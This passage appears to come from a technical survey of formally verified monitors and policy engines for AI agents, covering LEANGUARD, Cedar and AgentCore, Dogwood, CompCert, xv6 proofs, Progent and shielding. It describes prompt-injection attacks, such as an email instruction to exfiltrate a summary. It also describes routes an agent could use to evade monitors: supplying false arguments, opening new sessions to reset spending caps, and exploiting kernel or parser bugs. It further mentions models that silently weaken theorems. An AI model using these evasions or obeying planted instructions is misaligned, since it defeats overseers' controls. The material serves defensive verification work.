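The judge model separately compared the executed calls with the benchmark's English policy. The rate of violations it flagged fell by about a third with feedback. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's errors. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations even though the database showed that the customer's line was abroad. Others were real violations that the Lean policy had no rule against, such as premature transfers to a human agent.

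The fall in task success from 72.7% to 70.9% with feedback is not statistically significant, but the fall to 68.9% with bare refusals is. The overall figure could still hide a real drop in one domain, since success with feedback rose by about 2.5 percentage points in both airline and telecom tasks but fell by 7.9 in retail. A repeat with one model and four runs per task found a similar pattern, with a drop of 11.9 points in retail. One retail rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, so it may account for part of the drop.

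Feedback also made agents less likely to repeat a call that had just failed, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The number of refused actions that an agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 34 to 48, still only 9.1% of the refused actions.

### Results under attack

The DTap figures depend as much on the permissions as on the proof. In these tests the agent could read the customer's records and public data but had no permission to change anything, so the guard would block the customer's own transfer as well as an attacker's. Every harmless task therefore failed in travel, finance and law, and nearly every one failed in medicine, where the guard refused even to register the patient. Outside medicine, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

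Telecom gives a better idea of what the method can do, because its harmless tasks rarely change data. The agents completed 75.1% of them without the guard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LEANGUARD has not been tested on whether it can keep attacks this low while allowing legitimate payments and bookings. The rates exclude runs that the benchmark could not score, which made up 10% of unguarded runs and 14% of guarded ones.

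Some attacks in the travel and customer-service domains need no tool call because the harm is in the reply itself, such as a false statement of policy or a request for a passport number. These attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it. In total, 289 attacks of all kinds succeeded against LEANGUARD. It allowed no call that changed data in any of them, and no call at all in 158. A better proof of the action check wouldn't have stopped any of these attacks.

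LEANGUARD also refused 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, which also limit the PocketFlow proof. The others included share orders without a price, which can't be checked against a budget in advance.

### Repairing a refused call

Once a policy is a Lean program, Lean can also search for a call that the policy would accept. If an agent with 60 units spent proposes to pay 70, the search can return a payment of 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Formally, it looks for arguments x′ that are an acceptable edit of the original x and for which the admission formula returns "allow". The search tries up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference and returns the first for which it can construct a proof. Lean's kernel then checks that proof.

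Sankar and colleagues ran this search on the recorded refusals after the experiments. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to the values of the arguments. Editing the arguments couldn't fix the others, because they needed something else, such as the customer's approval or an earlier login, or because no call should have been made. The search repaired 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

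The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment does not measure whether repairs help. It does offer some indirect evidence, since in 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But an agent that finds the right correction is probably doing better on the task anyway.

The proof also covers only admissibility. A person writes the definition of an acceptable edit, and that definition has to account for things like whether a customer minds paying by card. A repaired call has to pass the ordinary check again, because the state may have changed since the search.

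### Checking a workflow with Lean4Agent

LEANGUARD decides on one call at a time and does not check whether the agent's plan makes sense. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check the plan. It represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are instructions to a language model, each with a list of the variables it reads and writes. Lean first checks the structure and reports an error if, for example, a node reads a variable that no earlier node produces.

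In the next check, every node has preconditions that must hold before it runs and postconditions that should hold afterwards. Lean tests whether the postconditions of earlier nodes imply each precondition. In one workflow for repairing software, the final step was meant to verify the repair using evidence from an earlier step. But the workflow was set up to run each step without the previous conversation, so the model would not have received that evidence. Lean reported the missing information before anyone ran the workflow.

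This check relies on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec: if a node's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies its postcondition. A reference monitor's proof doesn't need this assumption, because it holds whatever the model returns. This check, by contrast, shows only that the plan is consistent, and doesn't protect against a model that makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. A third check compares the record of an actual run with the postconditions to find the step that failed. It uses Lean for precise conditions, Python for conditions such as whether a web address works, and a language model as judge for the rest.

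To test whether consistency matters in practice, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, workflows that passed the check solved an average of 58.3%, and those that failed solved 43.5%, a difference of 14.8 points. The difference was 9.1 points on 100 questions about AI research papers, and 11.9 points averaged over both benchmarks.

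Six workflows per benchmark is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show that fixing the reported fault would produce the same gain. Wang and colleagues note that the passing workflows also tended to have better retry loops, which would help even without the Lean check. A language model generated the conditions. A manual review of 1,460 of them found 36 errors, and correcting these changed no verdict.

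They also used the third check to revise workflows after a failed run, which raised the share of programming problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%. Some of this gain may come from having another attempt at the same problem, with test results to guide the revision. On the paper questions, which had no test results, revisions guided by the check solved more of the initially failed questions than revisions by a language model alone, by about seven percentage points.

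### Cedar as a policy language for agents

Companies that want a verified check without writing Lean can use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource under stated conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. This rule resembles LEANGUARD's formula but lacks its separate requirements.

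LEANGUARD and Cedar handle evaluation errors differently. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error and decides using the others. Ignoring a faulty permit is fail-closed, but ignoring a forbid that refers to a misspelt attribute may let a broad permit allow a call that LEANGUARD would refuse. Cedar relies instead on a validator, which checks every policy before deployment against a schema that lists the existing types and attributes. Disselkoen and colleagues proved in Lean that a policy accepted by the validator never produces a type error, as long as requests also fit the schema.

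Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes its policies easy to analyse. *Cedar* (2024), the main paper on the language, describes a verified compiler from policies to a decidable fragment of SMT. An SMT solver can then compare two versions of a policy, as Google's tool does for CEL. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this kind of comparison as a reason NVIDIA chose Cedar for its agent sandboxes.

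AWS uses Cedar for agents in Policy, a part of its Amazon Bedrock AgentCore service. AWS announced Policy's general release on 3 March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway receives the agent's tool calls and refuses any that no policy permits. Developers can write rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The validator checks the translated rules against a schema generated from the tools' descriptions, and a solver looks for logical mistakes.

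AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of what the solver detects. In one, a policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund the first was meant to permit, though each looks reasonable alone. In another example, a rule forbids bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and a developer adds the condition that the order must also exceed 200 units. The rule now blocks fewer discounts, though the change looks like a tightening, so an order of 73 units gets a discount that the old version refused.

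The solver can't check a policy against an intention that nobody has formalised. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be "$500 or less" but implements this as `context.input.amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but no general test for inconsistent, overly permissive or overly restrictive policies would catch it.

Trusted facts matter as much in AgentCore as in LEANGUARD. A customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, but the arguments of a call come from the model. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the call's arguments. A model could therefore issue a late refund by supplying a false date, unless the tool compares the date with its own records.

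### Adding history to Cedar

Cedar considers one request at a time, so a rule that limits each refund to $500 permits any number of $499 refunds. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events, such as a running total within a time window. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a mistake that the new conditions make possible. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a cap of $5,000, a policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. This is the same race as the one between two paying agents. Changing one word makes the policy add up requests instead, so that it refuses the third.

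InfoQ reports that Cedar's solver-based analysis doesn't support conditions on history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A developer who adds a spending total to a policy therefore can't use that analysis to compare two versions of it, even though the rules have become harder to read.

In the payments example, a Dogwood policy on AgentCore would count spending only within a single session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that AgentCore records each session's events separately, that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and that a new session starts a new count. An agent that can open sessions could therefore spend 100 units in each. Enforcing a daily limit requires either ordinary software outside the agent's control to assign the whole day's spending to one session, or the bank to keep the total.

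AWS is still extending these tools. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes a service, in preview since December, that turns a company's written procedures into rules for agents. The service also searches for combinations of permissions that would allow an unintended action.

### A proved model and a tested engine

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a simpler version of the program that evaluates Cedar policies in Lean and proved their theorems about that version. The theorems do not apply directly to the production program, which is written in Rust. The Lean model has about 1,700 lines and the proofs 5,700, compared with 15,700 lines of production code. They proved, among other things, that a satisfied forbid always overrides a permit, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and that every function terminates. The proof about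 the validator was by far the hardest, at nearly 4,700 lines.

The developers compare the two versions by differential testing. A program generates millions of random policies and requests, sends each to both versions, and reports any disagreement. Each decision takes microseconds, so these tests can run for six hours every day. Parts without a Lean model, such as the parser, have their own random tests. One checks that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

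Work on the Lean model and its proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing uncovered 21, 10 of them by comparing the Lean and Rust versions. Sometimes the Lean version was wrong, as when it rejected a valid form of internet address that the Rust version accepted. One of the four bugs found through Lean made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The developers found it while trying to prove that a recursive function terminates, which Lean requires. Random testing had missed it because the chance of generating such an input was extremely small.

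Running the Lean version itself would have made the comparison unnecessary, as it is for LEANGUARD's decision procedure. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because few programmers know Lean, useful libraries were missing, and engineers would have had to trace failures through machine-generated C code. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged that the verification tools available in 2024 couldn't handle enough of Rust.

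Their choice means that the code that makes the decisions can still contain errors. The Rust engine once implemented Cedar's `in` operator incorrectly. That operator checks, for instance, whether a user belongs to a group, so it can determine who gets access. The random tests never produced an input that revealed the mistake, and no theorem about the Lean model could have ruled it out.

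## Proving compiled code correct in Rocq (Coq)

A monitor such as LEANGUARD runs the same definition that its theorems describe, but a compiler still has to translate that definition, and the result runs on a language runtime and an operating system. A fault in the compiler, runtime or operating system can break the spending limit even though every theorem about the policy remains true. Much of the work on proving these lower layers correct uses Rocq.

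### What can fail beneath a proved policy

Before a monitor can evaluate s + x ≤ 100, a parser has to turn the model's text into a call with a number x. If a parser written in C writes past the end of its buffer, a crafted request can overwrite neighbouring memory, which might hold s.

The language runtime can have the same kind of fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a version of the zlib compression library that came with a correctness proof in Lean. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or mutated inputs. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

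Compilers and sandboxes also contain logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit invariants. These bugs seldom cause the crashes that automated tests look for, so Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the two best was to have the model attempt an informal proof that the program is correct and treat every failure as a possible bug. This led to a five-line program in "safe" Rust that reads memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler should reject such programs, but it had accepted this kind for more than seven years. Cedar's engine and Khan's gate are both written in Rust. Anthropic also found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a user-supplied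 program is safe to run inside the kernel. An agent that got a malicious program past that verifier might be able to tamper with a monitor on the same machine.

### CompCert and proofs about source code

Rocq is known for its use in both mathematics and software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among Rocq's landmarks a 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, about 60,000 lines long, and CompCert, an optimising C compiler from the same year. CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

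CompCert's main theorem concerns a source program S and the machine program M that the compiler produces from it. If S has no undefined behaviour, then

Behaviours(M) ⊆ Behaviours(S)

A behaviour is what an outside observer could record, such as the program's inputs and outputs. The theorem is a refinement result, meaning that the machine program may do only what the source program allows. CompCert translates in stages, each into a slightly lower-level language, and each stage has its own proof. If no stage adds behaviours, the whole chain adds none. So if someone proves that every behaviour of a monitor's C code keeps spending within 100, every behaviour of the compiled monitor does too.

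Undefined behaviour is behaviour the C standard does not define, such as what happens when a program reads past the end of an array. CompCert guarantees nothing about a program with such errors, so the source-level proof has to rule them out first.

Language models can now greatly reduce the work of proving compilers correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved one transformation correct in CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs. The proof has about 7,800 lines and took about four days, whereas a comparable proof by hand took several months. A person chose the next goal and explained the reasoning when the model got stuck, but wrote no proof code. The post also warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

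### Proofs about machine code

The alternative to verifying a compiler is to prove a theorem about the bytes it produces. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that the compiler then no longer has to be trusted, and that one model of the processor works for programs compiled from any source language. Griffin, Dongol and Raad built a framework for such proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. It works even when the source code is unavailable, as it may be for a commercial tool.

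A proof about machine code is more detailed than one about source code, because it has to follow registers and memory addresses instead of variables and justify every trick the compiler used. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives an example in which the compiler, GCC, replaces a division by 360. The program has a table whose entries are 360 bytes long, and it needs to turn a distance in bytes into an entry number. GCC shifts the number right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a huge constant M chosen so that 45 × M leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. Processor arithmetic discards multiples of 2⁶⁴, so multiplying by M has the same effect as dividing by 45, provided the division is exact. For a distance of 720 bytes, the shift gives 90, and 90 × M is 2 × 45 × M, which comes out as 2. The machine-code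 proof must cover all these steps, which a proof about the C code would not mention, and someone has to repair it if a new compiler version produces different instructions.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved correct the compiled code of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel used in teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which become 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. With Claude Code writing proofs, the work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it, and another bug in the official RISC-V model that the proof relies on.

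Their theorem implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory or re-enter the kernel except at a fixed entry point, which bears directly on Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. The proof allows the user program to do anything, as the PocketFlow proof does with the language model. It is an induction over processor cycles that considers, at each cycle, every instruction the program might contain. The first version of the invariant required the processor core to stay awake while a user program runs. The step obligation then failed, because one RISC-V instruction lets a user program put the core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended the invariant to allow it.

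xv6 runs on several cores at once, so its proof also has to deal with races like the one between two paying agents. It uses concurrent separation logic, in which a proof may refer to a piece of memory only if it owns it. A lock holds the ownership of the data it protects. Code that acquires the lock gains ownership, and it must return the data in good order when it releases the lock. Applied to the payments example, the lock would own s. A payment routine that takes the lock can check s + x ≤ 100 and update s as if no other agent existed, even though the update may compile to a separate load, addition and store. A routine that reads s without the lock has no ownership of s, so its proof fails at the first read.

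The theorem has limits that matter for a monitor. It covers safety but not liveness, and it doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets. It also leaves the system's output unspecified after a user overwrites the shell's program file, although the kernel's own invariants still hold. Similarly, if an agent could overwrite the file containing its monitor, the kernel would run the agent's replacement and still be correct.

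### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Proving a whole kernel correct required a specification of the whole kernel. Most libraries have no specification, but many have fuzz tests. A fuzz test passes inputs to the library through a small piece of code, called an entry point here, and checks for crashes. This implies a property that someone can try to prove, namely that no input causes a crash.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem did this for libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers expressed the expected outcome of each fuzz test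 as a property of a compiled RISC-V program, Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof has more than 180 lines per kernel instruction, although its total includes proofs about the shell and other programs. Concurrency and the xv6 theorem's much stronger guarantees probably explain much of the difference.

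Because Rocq's kernel checks all these lines, people need to read only the statements of the theorems and the model of the machine.

Trying to prove the libraries correct also exposed bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. A fault like this could let a crafted message corrupt a monitor. The fixes may help more people than the proofs do, because a corrected source file benefits everyone who compiles it, on any processor.

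### What "no crash" covers

For a given entry point, the theorem is roughly the following:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program accesses memory it has no right to use, for example by writing past the end of a buffer. An assertion is a check that a programmer puts in the code, such as "this length is never negative". The theorem therefore covers more than visible crashes, and how much more depends on which assertions the programmers wrote.

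The theorem does not guarantee that the program's output is right. A parser that reads "70" as 7 and exits normally still satisfies it. The monitor then checks 60 + 7 ≤ 100 and allows the payment, but if the bank's software reads the same text as 70, the day's total is 130. To rule this out, someone must specify what the parser should return. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a property of this stronger kind in the same project, namely that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format. Few libraries have such a precise standard to prove against.

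The remaining limits concern what was in the model:

- **Other ways into the library.** A library function that no chosen entry point calls has no guarantee.
- **Threads.** The model has a single-threaded program, so races between threads lie outside it.
- **Linking.** The program is static, meaning that it contains its own copy of every library it uses. Most deployed programs load shared libraries when they start.
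- **The environment.** The model includes Linux's behaviour and a fixed memory budget. If real Linux or real hardware behaves differently, the theorem may not apply.

EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, and proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies to the patched version, so a company still running the old release has no guarantee.

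The choice of processor is a larger obstacle in practice. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified programs run on RISC-V and use musl, a simpler C library. A deployed copy of the same parser therefore consists of different bytes, and nobody has proved anything about them.

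Two security firms, Zellic and V12, are working on this gap. Their system, written in Lean, models single-threaded, statically linked x86 programs on Linux. Leip shows why x86 with glibc is harder than RISC-V by comparing their versions of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the x86 version that glibc selected has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The firms have proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes a particular processor model and a kernel that always grants certain memory requests, and it does not rule out a crash during start-up.

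Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties proved instead. That would be an improvement here, because "verified parser" could mean that the parser never crashes on inputs under 64 MB or that it always returns the right number, and a spending limit needs both properties. Keles also notes that even well-studied systems such as CompCert have had bugs. Those systems had years of expert review, which most AI-written proofs will never get.

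### Proofs about learning algorithms

Rocq can also prove theorems about how AI systems learn. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. In the simplest setting there is a finite set of situations, and for each action the reward and the probabilities of what happens next are known. Value iteration computes the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) by repeatedly improving an estimate V of how much future reward each situation offers:

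V_new(q) = max over actions a of [ R(q, a) + γ · E(V(q′)) ]

R(q, a) is the reward for action a in situation q, and E(V(q′)) is the average estimate for the situation that follows. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. If γ is 0.9 and the largest error starts at 100, it is at most 90 after one round and at most about 0.5 after fifty. The estimates therefore converge to the true values.

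Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2021) proved this in Rocq in their *CertRL* project. They also covered policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Some of them later formalised Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about procedures that learn from noisy samples. In Lean, Zhang (2025) proved the convergence of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without a table of probabilities.

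These theorems describe the result of a process that continues forever, usually with a separate table entry for every situation. A language model has no such table, its training stops after a finite number of steps, and it is then used in situations that never occurred in training. None of the theorems therefore establishes what a particular trained network will do.

The algorithm converges to the best policy for the reward it is given, so even perfect convergence would not protect the spending limit. Suppose the reward is 1 for every invoice paid and 0 for a refusal, with no penalty for overspending. At s = 60, with a single invoice for 70 waiting, the best policy is to pay it, so the convergence theorem guarantees that the agent will learn to break the limit.

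### Choosing between Rocq, Lean and a program verifier

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus work differently from proof assistants. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code, and the verifier turns them into proof obligations for an SMT solver. Nobody has to write a detailed proof if the solver succeeds, but if it fails, the programmer may learn little about why.

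| Tool | Best suited to | Trusted besides the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | New components written in Dafny | The verifier, its solver and the compiler |
| Verus | Rust code that will go into production | The verifier, its solver and the Rust compiler |
| Lean | A monitor's decision procedure that also runs as the program | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
| Rocq, on machine code | Parsers, kernels and other low-level code | Rocq's kernel and the model of the machine |

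Anthropic's project used Verus as well as Rocq. OpenNET describes an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Only testing could check that account against CPython itself, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

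The choice between Rocq and Lean depends less on the kind of code than it once did. Rocq has the longer record with compilers and low-level software, and the xv6 proof builds on Iris, an established Rocq library for concurrent separation logic. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since ported their whole development to Lean, and Zellic and V12 began in Lean. A team is probably best off with whichever system already has a model of its processor and the libraries it needs.

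For a typical spending monitor, Lean or Verus is the sensible place to start, because the decision procedure is short and the team can run the code it has proved. The zlib case supports starting there. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the application code compiled from Lean had no memory errors in 105 million runs, and that the two bugs found were both outside the part covered by proofs. Machine-code proofs become worth the effort for the parser that reads hostile text and for the kernel that keeps the agent away from the monitor's memory.

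## Discharging proof obligations while the agent runs

Developers finish proofs about a policy, a monitor or a kernel before the agent starts. When the agent proposes pay(40), the monitor still has to establish that this payment is allowed now, while the agent waits. Finding a proof can take hours or months. Checking a finished proof is usually much quicker, and running a program already proved correct requires no new proof.

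AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the largest proof for the policy language Cedar took 18 person-days to develop. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the models in 185 seconds, and the compiled Lean model evaluates a test input in 5 microseconds on average. The model could evaluate about 37 million inputs in the time Lean takes to check the proofs and compile the models once.

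### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Before the agent runs | For each action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved procedure | Prove the decision program correct for all inputs | Run the program | Writing the proof, and trusting the compiler |
| Solver query | Translate the policy into formulas | Send a formula to an SMT solver | Unpredictable time, and trusting the solver |
| Supplied proof | Fix the policy and write a small proof checker | The agent finds a proof and the monitor checks it | The agent's search, and safe actions it can't prove safe |
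| Shield | Compute the safe actions for every state | Look up the current state | A finite model of the environment, which may be huge |

*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes the engine that decides whether to allow AWS customers' requests. Like LEANGUARD, it is a proved procedure, but it is much larger. Its developers wrote it in Dafny and compiled it to readable Java. Before deployment, they compared its behaviour with the existing system's on 10¹⁵ production samples.

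The airline checker by Winston and colleagues queries a solver for each action. These queries are most useful when something about the action is undetermined, as in a plan with several possible outcomes.

A monitor can also save the solver for changes of policy, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do. Progent compares each tool call with a list of rules and refuses it if no rule allows it. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Suppose the current policy allows payments up to 40 and an update would allow payments up to 30. Z3 searches for a payment that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

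x ≤ 30 ∧ ¬(x ≤ 40)

Z3 finds no payment that the update allows and the old policy forbids, so the update only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If the update allowed payments up to 70, Z3 could return x = 50, and Progent would ask for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, where 6% of policy updates needed approval. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But they approved every update automatically in that experiment, so Z3's comparison can't have contributed to the fall. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

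### Proofs that the agent supplies

The idea of sending a proof along with a program comes from George Necula and Peter Lee, who in the 1990s wanted an operating system kernel to run code from untrusted authors. In their method, called proof-carrying code, the author does the hard part:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, for example that the code may read only the memory that holds the current network packet.
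2. The author compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof.
3. The kernel computes, from the code it has received, the exact statement that must be true for the code to be safe.
4. A small checker tests whether the attached proof establishes that statement.
5. If it does, the kernel runs the code without further checks.

The kernel itself computes the statement to be proved, so it rejects code that comes with a valid proof of something else. If somebody tampers with the code, the statement changes and the old proof normally fails. Necula and Lee reported in 1996 that checking packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program.

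An agent could attach a proof to a tool call in the same way. This helps when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. It would be pointless for a single payment, because checking a proof of 60 + 40 ≤ 100 is no easier than evaluating the condition. But suppose an agent has to charge 200 invoices to five departmental budgets without exceeding any of them. Finding an allocation may take a long search, but to check one, the monitor only has to add up the charges to each budget. The allocation doesn't look like a logical proof, but it is a certificate, meaning evidence that a small program can check. The monitor must take the budgets from its own records, because a correct proof may rely on outdated balances.

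In *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue, 2025), Meijer proposes that agents should have to prove their plans safe before carrying them out. In the main example, a user asks an agent to fetch and summarise her emails. One email contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address without telling her, and an ordinary agent obeys. Meijer would have the agent write its whole plan before it fetches anything, as a structured list of tool calls in which a name such as `emails_fetched` stands for a result that doesn't exist yet. Because the plan is complete before the agent fetches the emails, text in them can't add a step.

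A planted instruction can still enter the plan through a tool's description. Meijer's policy therefore forbids data from fetched emails to flow into the body of a message addressed outside the company. CodeQL, a tool that analyses programs without running them, can trace the data through the plan and find the forbidden flow. The monitor then rejects the plan before the agent fetches any emails.

In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model's plan calls `delete_file("*.txt")`, which deletes every text file. This plan satisfies a specification that only requires the two files to be gone afterwards. Meijer adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, which says that `delete_file` leaves every file that doesn't match its pattern. Strictly speaking, the plan also needs a frame condition, that every file other than foo.txt and bar.txt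 remains. With both conditions, a verifier can accept a plan that deletes the two files by name and reject the one with the wildcard.

In these examples the agent supplies a plan but no proof. CodeQL, Z3 or Dafny would have to do the reasoning, as Dafny does in SOTERIA, so the monitor carries out the search. Proof-carrying code would shift that work to the agent, and current models are increasingly able to do it.

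### Safe actions computed in advance

Checking the immediate effect of an action may not be enough. Suppose an agent that has spent 75 units rents a server for 10 units an hour, with a minimum of three hours. The first charge brings the total to 85, which is within the limit, but the third brings it to 105, and by then the monitor can't prevent the overspending. A shield blocks such an action because its designers have computed in advance the states from which the agent can still stay safe.

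Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed the method for agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield for this tank takes five steps to build:

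1. Write the safety rule as an automaton in which some states count as unsafe.
2. Write a second automaton, called the abstraction, that describes which water levels can follow which actions. It can be crude, but it must include everything the real tank might do.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses the next observation, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The tank's game has 602 states.
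4. Find the set W of winning states, from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does. Start with all the safe states, remove any state in which some observation leaves the agent with no action that stays inside the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In each state, allow exactly the actions that lead to a state in W.

In symbols, the shield computes

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

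where g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the next state after action a.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in, so a level of 94 could reach 100. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always enforces the rule and that, given the abstraction, it blocks no more than it has to. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement is reasonable for a valve, but a monitor for payments should refuse an unsafe payment rather than make a different one.

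With ordinary payments, every state with s ≤ 100 is a winning state, because the monitor can always refuse the next payment. The shield then allows exactly the payments with s + x ≤ 100, which are 5,050 of the 10,100 combinations of total and request. The server rental requires looking ahead, so the shield refuses to start a rental once s exceeds 70.

A lookup table for one budget is small, but a table for ten separate budgets of 100 units must cover about 10²⁰ combined states, while the corresponding formula needs only ten comparisons. A shield also needs a finite model of the environment, and nobody has one for a shell or the open web. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield may allow any action from then on. A spending monitor should instead refuse every payment until somebody has corrected the model.

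Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) move the computation to run time, so designers don't have to analyse every state in advance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) handles rules with parameters, such as a spending limit that a manager can change. Researchers have also developed shields for several agents at once and for agents that observe only part of their environment.

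### The Lean-Agent Protocol's five microseconds

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, published in April, Rashie (2026) presents the Lean-Agent Protocol and claims it can provide a machine-checked proof for every action fast enough for high-frequency trading. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital, and Harmonic's theorem-proving system, Aristotle, translates them into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the protocol expresses "this trade obeys the rules" as a mathematical statement and allows the trade only if Lean's kernel verifies a proof of it. Rashie reports that each verification takes about 5 microseconds.

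That figure comes from the AWS article on Cedar, not from a measurement of the protocol. In AWS's differential tests, which compare Cedar's Lean model with its Rust engine, the Lean model took 5 microseconds per input and the Rust engine took 7. These tests don't prove anything, and the Rust engine makes Cedar's decisions in production.

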